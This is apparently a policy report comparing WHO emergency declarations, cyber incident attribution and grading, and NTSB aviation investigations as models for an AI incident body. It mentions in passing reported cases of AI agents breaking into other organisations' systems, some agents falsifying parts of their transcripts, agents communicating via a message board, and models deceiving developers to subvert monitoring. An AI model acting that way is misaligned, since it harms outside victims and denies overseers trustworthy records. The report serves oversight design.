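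A second body that can declare an emergency is another safeguard. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, declared mpox a continental emergency in August 2024, a day before WHO made its own declaration. *Day Zero* (2026), a statement from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, reports that Africa CDC was also consulting its experts in May 2026 about declaring a continental emergency over Ebola. If both bodies rely on the same government reports, the second provides little independent confirmation, but a government that wants to delay an alarm would have to persuade both to wait.

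An AI body should also accept informal reports from victims, security firms and employees. A company would have a fixed time to confirm or deny these reports. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring had no comparable body to report to.

WHO also grades the danger by place. In late May 2026 it rated the Ebola risk as very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low elsewhere. An AI body could grade warnings by type of system, rating the July attack as a serious warning about research agents running without safeguards and a weaker one about ordinary chatbots. Some of the people who argued about the attack were talking about different systems, and a graded declaration would have made this obvious.

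### Where the comparison fails

A government loses exclusive access to a virus once people carry it abroad. In January 2020 a team in Shanghai published the genome of the new coronavirus without official permission, which let laboratories around the world develop tests. Two days later Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China. After that, China could still withhold information about what was happening in Wuhan, but other countries could study the virus themselves.

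An AI company may hold the only copy of a model and its logs, which is why METR's investigators depended on what OpenAI chose to supply. Hugging Face's logs were the closest equivalent to a second laboratory's sample, and they existed only because the agents had attacked a company outside OpenAI. If an incident stays inside the company, outsiders have no evidence of their own to test.

Outbreak investigators don't always have easy access to samples either. WHO (2026) reported in July that its member states were still negotiating the rules for sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them. Even with a sample, investigators can miss a virus if they use the wrong test. The GeneXpert testing platform, for example, can't detect Bundibugyo virus. But another laboratory with the right test can correct the mistake, as happened with the case in Kinshasa.

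A laboratory test can identify the virus that infected a patient, but no equivalent test exists for misalignment. Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to revise its explanation of why its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

WHO can also compare a new epidemic with earlier ones to help judge how bad it might become. According to Xinhua, the 2026 outbreak averaged more than 90 confirmed cases a day in its first 95 days, well above the two largest previous Ebola epidemics at the same stage. Nobody has a similar record of AI incidents that grew into catastrophes, so an AI body would have to rely much more on disputed theory to judge an event's significance.

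An AI body could have an easier job than WHO in one respect, because AI companies have to obey the laws of the countries where they operate, whereas sovereign governments can refuse to let WHO's investigators in. The European Commission already has legal powers over AI companies, though perhaps not over models still in testing. An AI body would need at least that much power, because it can't count on another country discovering the model independently, as can happen when a disease reaches hospitals abroad.

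## How are cyber incidents attributed and graded?

Cyber security has no equivalent of WHO. When hackers break into a company, the victim, a security firm and a government may each announce who did it without waiting for the others. Deciding how serious an attack was, or what went wrong, is a separate job. The US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated what went wrong in attacks until the government dismissed its members in January 2025, and the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre grades the severity of attacks from one to five.

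### Who did it?

The victim of a cyberattack has its own logs, any malicious software the attackers left behind and perhaps a ransom note. This evidence is usually enough to show that an attack occurred but not who was behind it, because attackers tend to work through other people's computers. In July 2026, Hugging Face could not tell who was behind an attack on it until its records were found to match OpenAI's.

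Victims' early statements can also be too optimistic. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its systems in late August 2025 to contain an attack. According to ITPro's *Jaguar Land Rover u-turns on cyber attack containment claims*, JLR said on 10 September that some data had been affected after all.

Security firms can compare break-ins across many victims. If the same server, piece of code or odd sequence of commands turns up in several of them, one group was probably behind them all. A firm can name the group long before it knows who its members are.

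Governments are best placed to link a group to named people or a foreign agency because they can intercept communications, recruit informants and order companies to hand over account records. But they often keep their best evidence secret. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on Sony Pictures less than a month after it came to light. Many security researchers doubted this because the FBI had published so little evidence. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer and set out their evidence in a 179-page complaint that outsiders could examine.

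Attackers sometimes plant false evidence. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, showed that someone had forged one of these features, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Resemblance to an earlier attack is therefore fairly weak evidence on its own.

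An attribution is more credible when victims, security firms and governments agree on it, because they have different evidence and different motives. A victim may prefer to blame a foreign state, since a breach by a spy agency is less embarrassing than one by teenage hackers. A security firm gains publicity by naming a culprit. A government may have diplomatic reasons to accuse a country or to keep quiet.

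According to *Cyber Conundrum* (2026), Microsoft revealed in 2023 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had got into American water, energy and transport networks. US security agencies said the group was preparing to disrupt them in a conflict, and the head of Australia's domestic spy agency has also spoken about it publicly. The three accounts aren't fully independent, because Microsoft and the agencies published on the same day and Australia shares intelligence with the United States. But Microsoft can draw on its customers' networks for different evidence from what spies can intercept, so the agreement makes the attribution more credible than any one announcement would.

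Attributing an attack is separate from grading its severity, and a government may publicly do neither. When JLR's factories stopped, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, said only that it was supporting the company (*NCSC statement*, 2025).

### The board that investigated Microsoft

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work in early 2022. Its members were senior officials from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and experts from private companies. The board investigated what had gone wrong in incidents and recommended changes, but didn't grade them by severity. Gizmodo's *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon* lists the board's main subjects as the Log4Shell software flaw, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 breach of Microsoft's email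 service.

The private members understood the technology but worked for companies that sold it or competed with those that did. The board required members with a conflict of interest to recuse themselves. Heather Adkins, the board's deputy chair and a security executive at Google, took no part in the Microsoft review. Recusal is a sensible rule, though it can exclude some of a board's most knowledgeable members from a review.

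The board had no subpoena power and relied on Microsoft's cooperation. The board's report, published in April 2024, found that a Chinese group had read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let it forge logins. The State Department discovered the intrusion partly because it had paid Microsoft extra for more detailed logs. Victims without those logs would have been much less likely to notice it. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

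The board also pressed Microsoft to correct its public account of the incident. In September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained the key. It later told the board that this explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct the public version until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Even then, Microsoft didn't know how the hackers had got the key. METR's terms at OpenAI ruled out this kind of scrutiny.

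The US government is a very large customer of Microsoft, which gave the company a good reason to help, so its cooperation doesn't show that a body without legal powers can generally get the help it needs. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which housed the board, asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress didn't.

The board's government members could have conflicts of interest too. Biden had ordered the board to begin with SolarWinds, a Russian operation that had breached several federal departments, including DHS. The board reviewed Log4Shell first and never fully reviewed SolarWinds. There may have been good practical reasons for this, but because a DHS official chaired the board, it was poorly placed to reassure anyone who suspected a conflict of interest.

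### Dismissed in the middle of a review

In January 2025 the Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into major American telephone companies. On 20 January, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting head of DHS issued a memo ending the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees, including the board. TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* notes that the memo didn't name the board. The stated reason, according to Security Magazine's *Trump administration dismisses Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* (2025), was to end the misuse of resources and put national security first.

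One dismissed member told Axios that the board had needed a few years to learn how to run investigations, and that the Salt Typhoon review was at an early stage. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any successors to start more or less from scratch, even with notes from the interviews (Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025).

Bellovin, a computer scientist who had served on another DHS committee, called the decision purely political in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) and predicted that the new committees would tell the administration what it wanted to hear. The memo also removed people who had nothing to do with the Salt Typhoon review, which is some evidence that it wasn't a plot to stop that review. But Bellovin's worry applies whatever the motive, because anyone who joins a committee after a mass dismissal knows it could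 happen again and may write more cautiously.

### A hurricane scale for cyber attacks

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit launched by the insurance company CFC and the law firm Weightmans, tries to measure how much a cyber attack has hurt the UK. According to CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale*, the centre grades an event only if it has a potential cost of more than £100 million, it affects several organisations, and there is enough data to assess it.

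The centre's analysts estimate the total cost from six measures, such as lost business, the cost of rebuilding computer systems and losses at suppliers. They then estimate how widely the harm has spread. A committee of experts places the event in a category from one to five, and the centre publishes the category with a report explaining it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, chairs the committee.

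The scale's second measure could be clearer. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* describes it as the number of people affected, while techUK's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* describes it as the number of UK organisations. These numbers can be very different, since an attack on one hospital group could affect a million patients.

The centre practised categorising events before it went public. Claims Mag (2024) reported that the centre would spend 2024 doing this without announcing the results, to improve its method. By the time hackers attacked several British retailers in April 2025, its scale was public and its committee had some experience.

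| | Retail attacks | Jaguar Land Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Attack became public | April 2025 | Early September 2025 |
| Centre published its grading | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Category | 2 | 3 |
| Estimated cost | £270 million to £440 million | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion |

The centre treated the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as one event because they happened close together, involved similar methods and were claimed by a single group. It left out the attack on Harrods because it had too little information. So even a body that grades damage may need to judge attribution, if only to decide how many events it is grading.

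Its central estimate for JLR was £1.9 billion, spread across more than 5,000 organisations. Wells (2025) notes that the figure could be higher if the attack had significantly affected operational technology, the systems that run factory machinery. The centre gave the attack a single category despite this uncertainty. One advantage of a coarse scale is that a committee can agree an attack belongs in Category 3 even when its members' loss estimates differ by several hundred million pounds.

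Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose hacking collective. The attack's grading would stand even if this link were wrong, because the factories were shut regardless of who attacked them.

### Which was more independent, faster and safer?

The review board and the monitoring centre had different jobs, so speed alone is not a fair way to compare them. Adding up losses is easier than finding out how a spy agency stole a key, and the board's report contained much more that nobody outside Microsoft had known. The board took nearly eight months from the announcement of its Microsoft review to the published report. The centre took about two months for the retailers and seven weeks for JLR. It had aimed for 30 days, though Computer Weekly reported at the launch that this target wasn't fixed.

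The centre is further from politicians but closer to insurers. Insurance Insider's *Cyber Monitoring Centre launches with Martin as technical committee chair* reports that CFC funds it. Insurers might benefit from high grades, which could frighten companies into buying cover, but they might prefer low grades if insurance contracts ever paid out according to the grade. There is no sign that money has influenced either 2025 grading, and the published method makes it harder to shift a grade quietly. But the centre would be easier to trust if several industries with opposing interests funded it.

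The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* says that the centre is "proving its value". Journalists have also started to treat it as an authority. TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history* calls the JLR grading "an official report", although the centre isn't part of the government. A body can apparently gain something like a legal mandate by publishing a rule and applying it in public.

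The board has the worse record on survival, since it lasted about three years. The centre has outlasted its first two public gradings, but these were a mild test because neither accused the government or the insurance industry of anything. A funder can also withdraw its money almost as easily as a minister can close a board by memo.

### Seven outages and a denial

In November 2026 seven large organisations had technical failures within six days. Many people suspected hackers or AI, and American officials had to persuade the public that there hadn't been an attack. The explanations below come from the organisations themselves or, for the grounding of flights, from officials. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) collected most of them.

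| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | A hidden Windows defect, exposed by maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Replacing copper wire flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A "technology issue" unrelated to cyber security |
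| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue, with no sign of a cyber attack |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Scheduled routine maintenance |

The aviation failure grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) reports that airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over the next few days.

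Coincidence is a more plausible explanation for a cluster like this than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrelated outages make the national news twice a week on average. Seven or more would then occur in the same week about once every four years. If journalists start reporting smaller failures once people are nervous, and the average rises to three a week, such a cluster would occur about every seven months. Journalists seem likely to have done this to some extent, since Apple's outage came to notice when a few thousand of its hundreds of millions of users reported problems.

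The most persuasive support for the denial came from two people who had little reason to protect the administration and something to gain from contradicting it. Chris Krebs, whom Trump fired in 2020 as head of the government's civilian cyber agency, CISA, said that the events looked connected but that "all the available evidence suggests that they're not". Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the evidence so far pointed to legitimate efforts to secure systems, though he still wanted to find out exactly what had happened. Neither is likely to have seen every organisation's logs.

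Detail also helped. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated eight days after its outage, explains that the defect affected only the configuration used by its email service, and that three normally harmless conditions then combined to make servers unresponsive. Engineers at Microsoft's large customers can look for flaws in an account that specific, but they could have checked little if it had said only "a software bug".

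The administration's statements were less helpful. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said on Fox News that officials had told him the events were unrelated. He then quoted an unnamed technology expert who believed the cause was "the SI", the administration's term for AI. Two days later Mullin told Congress he was "98% confident" that foreign adversaries weren't responsible, according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*. He didn't explain where the figure came from. President Trump said "It's fine", as quoted in The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026).

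Some of the administration's allies weren't satisfied. Republican senator Rick Scott said people felt they weren't getting the whole story, and that he felt the same. CISA, which might have reassured them, had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since early 2025 and had lost staff to budget cuts. The Cyber Safety Review Board could have examined the outages, but it no longer had any members. A bipartisan bill would set up a new board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

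Officials also said that nobody had attacked these systems, that the failures were separate and, less consistently, that AI wasn't to blame. The first claim is well supported for a denial made so early. The other two are more complicated, because Warner and others thought that AI tools were finding so many software flaws that organisations were breaking things in the rush to fix them. If so, the outages shared a background cause that included AI, even without a common attacker.

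ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that some analysts considered this plausible. But replacing copper wire isn't an urgent software fix, and Microsoft's summary mentions only planned maintenance. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained to ABC that "no one has fully explained anything". That is a little harsh on Microsoft and the aviation agency, but fair for most of the outages in the table.

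Finding "no evidence" of an attack is reassuring only if the search was thorough. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the government had reached its view "after a great deal of diligence", but he didn't say which logs it had examined or whether it had relied on the companies' word. Anthropic's search for further break-ins by its models had faults, but the company disclosed the number of transcripts and described its method. A body that announces that an AI warning shot has not occurred should publish at least that much, because people can't otherwise tell a careful search from a cursory one.

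### What this means for grading AI incidents

The monitoring centre published its categories before the JLR incident, so nobody could accuse it of drawing them to fit. An AI body should also publish its categories in advance, but it couldn't copy the centre's scale. That scale is based on loss, which is useful for grading disasters but leaves out near misses. The Hugging Face incident would almost certainly have fallen below its £100 million threshold.

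Grading an AI incident should also be separate from assigning blame. A company has less reason to fight a finding that its agents broke into another company's servers than a finding that its managers were negligent, and the first finding can be ready much sooner. The two can't be fully separated for AI, because how worrying an incident is depends partly on whether the agents acted on their own or on someone's instructions. A grade based on early evidence would therefore have to be provisional.

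Protecting the body from abolition is harder. A founding law would have saved the review board from a one-page change of policy, but a law isn't enough. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* describes how Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency, which left it without the quorum it needed to operate. Its staff or its one remaining member could still publish a report on a surveillance law, because the board had already opened a project on it. An AI body could have a similar rule, requiring its staff to publish their findings if somebody removes the board during an investigation.

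## How do aviation investigators establish what happened?

Aviation investigators have to explain why an aircraft crashed, whereas the Cyber Monitoring Centre can grade an attack without explaining it. The investigators follow rules that nearly every country has accepted, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the rules but seldom takes part in investigations.

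Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2010), the "sole objective" of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors can still try to establish blame, but only in separate proceedings.

### From the crash to the final report

The country where the crash happened leads the investigation, unless it hands the job to another country. It must notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured. Each can send a representative, along with advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. If an Ethiopian airline's American-built airliner crashes in Ethiopia, for instance, Ethiopia leads and the United States has a right to take part.

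The visiting representatives can examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and join the discussions about the cause. In return, they have to share what they know and can't reveal findings without the lead country's consent. The lead country appoints an investigator-in-charge, who controls the wreckage and the two flight recorders. One logs the aircraft's movements and controls, and the other records sound in the cockpit.

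A preliminary report is due within 30 days. It sets out established facts and doesn't have to give a cause. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the report goes to ICAO and the lead country may keep it confidential. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, says that under the 2024 edition of Annex 13, investigators should publish a preliminary report if the accident has attracted a lot of public attention.

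The lead country later sends a draft of the final report to the other participants, who have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. If it rejects a comment, it should append the comment to the report. It should publish the final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. If it does neither, another participating country can ask for permission to publish the safety issues itself. The lead country can refuse, but as IFALPA describes the rule, 30 days without a reply counts as permission.

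Annex 13 also covers near misses, which it calls "serious incidents". The country where one happens must investigate if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg, even if nobody was hurt.

### An investigator with legal powers

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. Congress created it in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Bad regulation can contribute to a crash, so in 1974 Congress moved the board out of the department. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes lawmakers' reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

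The NTSB has powers that METR did not have at OpenAI. Its investigators can enter an accident site, take wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas that federal courts enforce. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the board alone decides how and when to test the evidence. It can also publish a company's confidential information when necessary to support a key finding, after giving at least ten days' notice.

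The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They vote in public on the "probable cause" and can publish dissents. Other agencies have no part in this decision. Members are still exposed to political pressure. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. The board still had enough members to operate, whereas dismissals at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board left it with too few.

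The NTSB can't order anyone to act on its findings. It issues safety recommendations, and it reports that recipients carried out 82% of the more than 12,700 it has closed. That is a good record for advice, though it excludes recommendations that are still open.

### Keeping the conclusion out of court

*Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018) traces the limits on using the board's reports in lawsuits to a bargain that Congress struck in 1934. The Commerce Department had begun investigating crashes in 1926 and at first published a few full reports, but it stopped publishing them after airlines objected. The department argued that publication would feed lawsuits and that pilots, whom it had no power to compel, would stop talking to investigators.

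The secrecy became hard to defend in 1931, when a crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. Investigators gave several conflicting explanations and had to retract them. In 1934 Congress required the department to publish the probable cause of every fatal crash and gave it the power to subpoena witnesses. In exchange, Congress barred the reports and the investigators' evidence from court.

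The law still bars anyone from using the board's report in a lawsuit for damages. The ban doesn't cover investigators' separate factual reports (eCFR, *§ 835.2 Definitions*). Judges have enforced the ban quite strictly. In one Georgia case, the plaintiffs offered to remove the board's name from their complaint but keep its findings, and the judge refused.

An AI company that expects an investigator's conclusions to be used in a lawsuit has good reason to send lawyers to the meetings instead of engineers. Banning those conclusions from court, as American law does for aviation, might make companies more open. But a ban that also covered the facts would hurt a victim such as Hugging Face, so the American compromise of excluding only the conclusions seems about right.

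### Why companies help to investigate their own crashes

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates roughly 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, according to NTSB's *The Party System*. It makes up for the shortage of staff by inviting manufacturers, airlines and other organisations to join an investigation as "parties". Only the FAA has a right to take part, because the law makes it a party to every aviation case.

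Parties to an NTSB investigation have to send people with technical knowledge. The agreement they sign, *Certification of Party Representative*, excludes lawyers and anyone representing insurers or claimants. It also forbids parties to withhold relevant information. If a company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it has to give the NTSB the findings.

The parties work in groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, and check the draft factual reports for accuracy. The NTSB's staff then analyse the facts without the parties. A party can submit its own theory of the cause, but the submission is public.

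Some of these companies may have caused the crash. Salon (1999) objected that the firms with the most to lose financially were helping to determine the cause. Boeing, for example, was a party to the investigation of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 that exploded off New York in 1996. The company told investigators that it had no studies on whether vapour in the centre fuel tank could ignite, but it had done one on military versions of the 747.

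Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, asked the research organisation RAND to examine the system. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that it works well in most circumstances, despite "inherent conflicts of interest" that could damage an investigation or appear to. The report recommended strengthening the system rather than scrapping it, and also raised concerns about the board's own training, equipment and facilities. Investigators who lack expertise depend more heavily on the company's experts.

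The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) mentions critics' proposals to get more of the expertise from government laboratories and universities. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but a university engineer is unlikely to know a particular Boeing valve as well as the people who designed it. The NTSB also argues that a manufacturer involved in the investigation learns of a defect sooner and can start fixing it. And the parties watch one another, because an airline would usually prefer that the fault be the manufacturer's.

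A bigger weakness may be that the NTSB often doesn't send investigators to the scene. Featherston and Sterman found in *Fly By* that between 2015 and 2023, NTSB investigators did not travel to at least 21.8% of fatal crashes in an average year. The FAA or others did the work on the scene. An NTSB official replied that the board keeps control of every investigation. But when the FAA does the scene work, the board relies on evidence gathered by the regulator it left in 1974 to be independent.

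The board enforces its rules. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. That June, a Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about the cause. According to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to its information and the right to question others at the hearing. The NTSB could penalize Boeing without losing evidence because it could still subpoena the company's records, but an AI evaluator that comes into conflict with its host may lose access to the evidence it needs.

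### EgyptAir 990

On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. The NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) explains that Egypt had the right to lead the investigation because the crash was in international waters and the aircraft was registered in Egypt. Egypt asked the NTSB to take over.

Both recorders survived. The captain had left the cockpit, and the relief first officer was at the controls. He said quietly, "I rely on God." About a minute later someone switched off the autopilot, apparently by hand, since the recorder picked up no warning tone. Eight seconds later the throttles moved to idle, and one second after that the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, put the aircraft into a dive. The officer repeated the phrase several more times. The captain came back, asked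 what was happening and called out, "Pull with me." By then the switches that supply fuel to both engines were off, and the two elevators were pointing in opposite directions.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the relief first officer's "flight control inputs". Egypt's investigators concluded only that the aircraft's known behaviour was consistent with a failure of two of the devices that move the right elevator. Learmount noted in Flight International that the two sides agreed only on the aircraft's path. The left and right elevators had moved in opposite directions, which the Americans thought fitted two pilots pulling against each other and the Egyptians thought fitted a mechanical fault.

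Egypt's conclusion spared its state-owned airline, and the US conclusion spared Boeing, an American company. But the evidence seems to favour the NTSB. A broken elevator can't move throttles or fuel switches. A pilot might move them in response to a sudden dive, but the throttles moved a second before it began. The NTSB also reported that none of the mechanical failures it examined matched the recorded movements.

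After two years of work, the NTSB had established what the controls did, to the second, but it stated that it had not determined why the officer acted as he did. Investigators first translated his phrase as "I place my fate in the hands of God", which sounds much more like a suicide than their later translation, "I rely on God". Egyptian officials told them that Egyptians often say this when starting an ordinary task.

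AI investigators are in some ways better placed, because an agent's written reasoning gives them far more information than a few words on a tape. But they have to interpret that reasoning, and Anthropic regretted relying on Claude's own account of what it had believed. AI investigators could follow the NTSB in stating firmly what a system did and admitting that its motive is unknown. They could also attach any dissenting response to their report, as the NTSB did with Egypt's, so that anybody can compare the two.

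### Grounding the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157. Before anyone had established why the second plane crashed, regulators had to decide whether to let the remaining MAX aircraft fly.

| Date in 2019 | What happened |
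|---|---|
| 11 March | China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX. The FAA told other countries that the aircraft was still airworthy |
| 12 March | The European Union's aviation regulator suspended MAX flights. The FAA said it had no basis for a grounding |
| 13 March | The United States grounded the MAX |
| 14 March | The Ethiopian aircraft's recorders arrived in France, where investigators would read them |
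| 4 April | Ethiopia published its preliminary report |

All three authorities acted before anyone had read the flight recorders. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, more than three and a half years later.

China reasoned that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off, and that the crashes looked similar. As a rough calculation, if the MAX had made 500,000 flights by then, and a modern airliner has one fatal crash in every five million, the expected number of crashes would be 0.1 and the chance of two or more about 0.5%. Airlines fly many types of aircraft, so one type will occasionally have a run of bad luck, but this was enough for regulators to think that something was probably wrong with the MAX, even without knowing the cause.

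The FAA waited for a physical link between the two crashes. It said on 13 March that improved satellite data on the flight path and evidence from the crash site had provided one. That standard was defensible, but dangerous to apply while the aircraft was still carrying passengers. China may have found it easier to act because the manufacturer was American, and the FAA had itself certified the aircraft. Acting early doesn't prove that China was impartial, but China had the better argument on the evidence available.

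The FAA also had a strong warning, and time to act on it, after the Lion Air crash. Attention turned to MCAS, software that could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying, judging that these instructions would be enough until Boeing had a fix ready. Its own analysis from December 2018, which a congressional committee later made public, estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

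The AI equivalent of grounding aircraft would be pausing a model or a type of test while investigators work. A temporary pause should require weaker evidence than declaring a cause, and the body that orders the pause should be able to lift it without embarrassment. AI regulators would have trouble copying China's reasoning, though, because it depends on knowing roughly how many flights there have been, and usually only the company knows how many times its agents have run.

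### Reporting the crash that didn't happen

The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before, on a flight from Bali. The same fault pushed its nose down, and the crew recovered with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They reported some of the problems but left out the most alarming ones. Indonesian investigators later listed the missing information as a contributing factor in the crash.

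Aviation has a system for collecting such warnings, which was also set up after one was missed. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes identifying details before it shares anything. Except in cases of accidents or crimes, the FAA agreed not to use the reports against the people who send them, and it will usually waive a penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within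 ten days.

NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports. It warns that the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. Even so, a single report can reveal a confusing chart or a faulty instrument, and NASA can alert the FAA and the airlines.

A similar channel would suit the OpenAI employees who worried about unmonitored tests, or the on-call staff who saw agents using a message board in June. It should belong to a body that can't fine the company or prosecute anyone. However, anonymity would be harder to protect than it is for pilots. Thousands of pilots might have misread the same chart, but perhaps a dozen people know about a particular test of an unreleased model, so their employer could guess who had talked. Employees would therefore have to rely more on legal protection from retaliation.

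### Where the comparison fails

People who want an AI equivalent of the NTSB can point to most of these features, but the NTSB has an advantage that no AI body would have. When an airliner crashes, somebody notices almost at once, and nobody can deny that it happened. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems months before anyone at Anthropic knew. An AI body would often have to establish that there was something to investigate, which the NTSB rarely has to do.

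Aircraft designs also change slowly. Hundreds of MAX aircraft were flying with the same software, so a finding about one applied to all of them, and the type was still in service years later. By the end of a twelve-month investigation of an AI model, the company might already have replaced it. OpenAI had deactivated the main model behind the July attack before METR's investigators arrived. The findings would still matter if the company kept using the same training methods, so an AI investigation should probably focus more on those than on the particular model. It should also publish facts within weeks, as Annex 13's preliminary reports are meant to do.

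AI investigators would also have less trustworthy evidence than aviation investigators. Regulators require airliners to carry recorders built to survive a crash, and pilots have no practical way to rewrite what the recorders have already stored. AI companies decide for themselves what to log and how long to keep it, and in July some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. An AI investigator would need records that the agents can't access, preferably with a second copy outside the company.

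## What criteria should an incident have to meet?

Aviation investigators know in advance which near misses they must look into, including the minimum weight of the aircraft involved. For AI, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 on what counts as an "incident". Its working definition includes near misses, but lawmakers have mostly defined incidents in terms of harm.

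These legal definitions are escalation criteria, meaning written conditions for when somebody must report an incident upward or declare it serious. They mostly govern confidential reports to a government office, which should have a much lower threshold than a public declaration. Yet some are so strict that the July attack on Hugging Face may not have met them.

### What companies have to report

Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is "serious" if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's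 draft guidance on serious incidents covers only a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice accept more specific rules. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that reasonable suspicion of a model's role in an infrastructure failure is enough to require a report. After the first report, a company must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

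California's law, usually called SB 53, requires companies to report "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
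- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception doesn't count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

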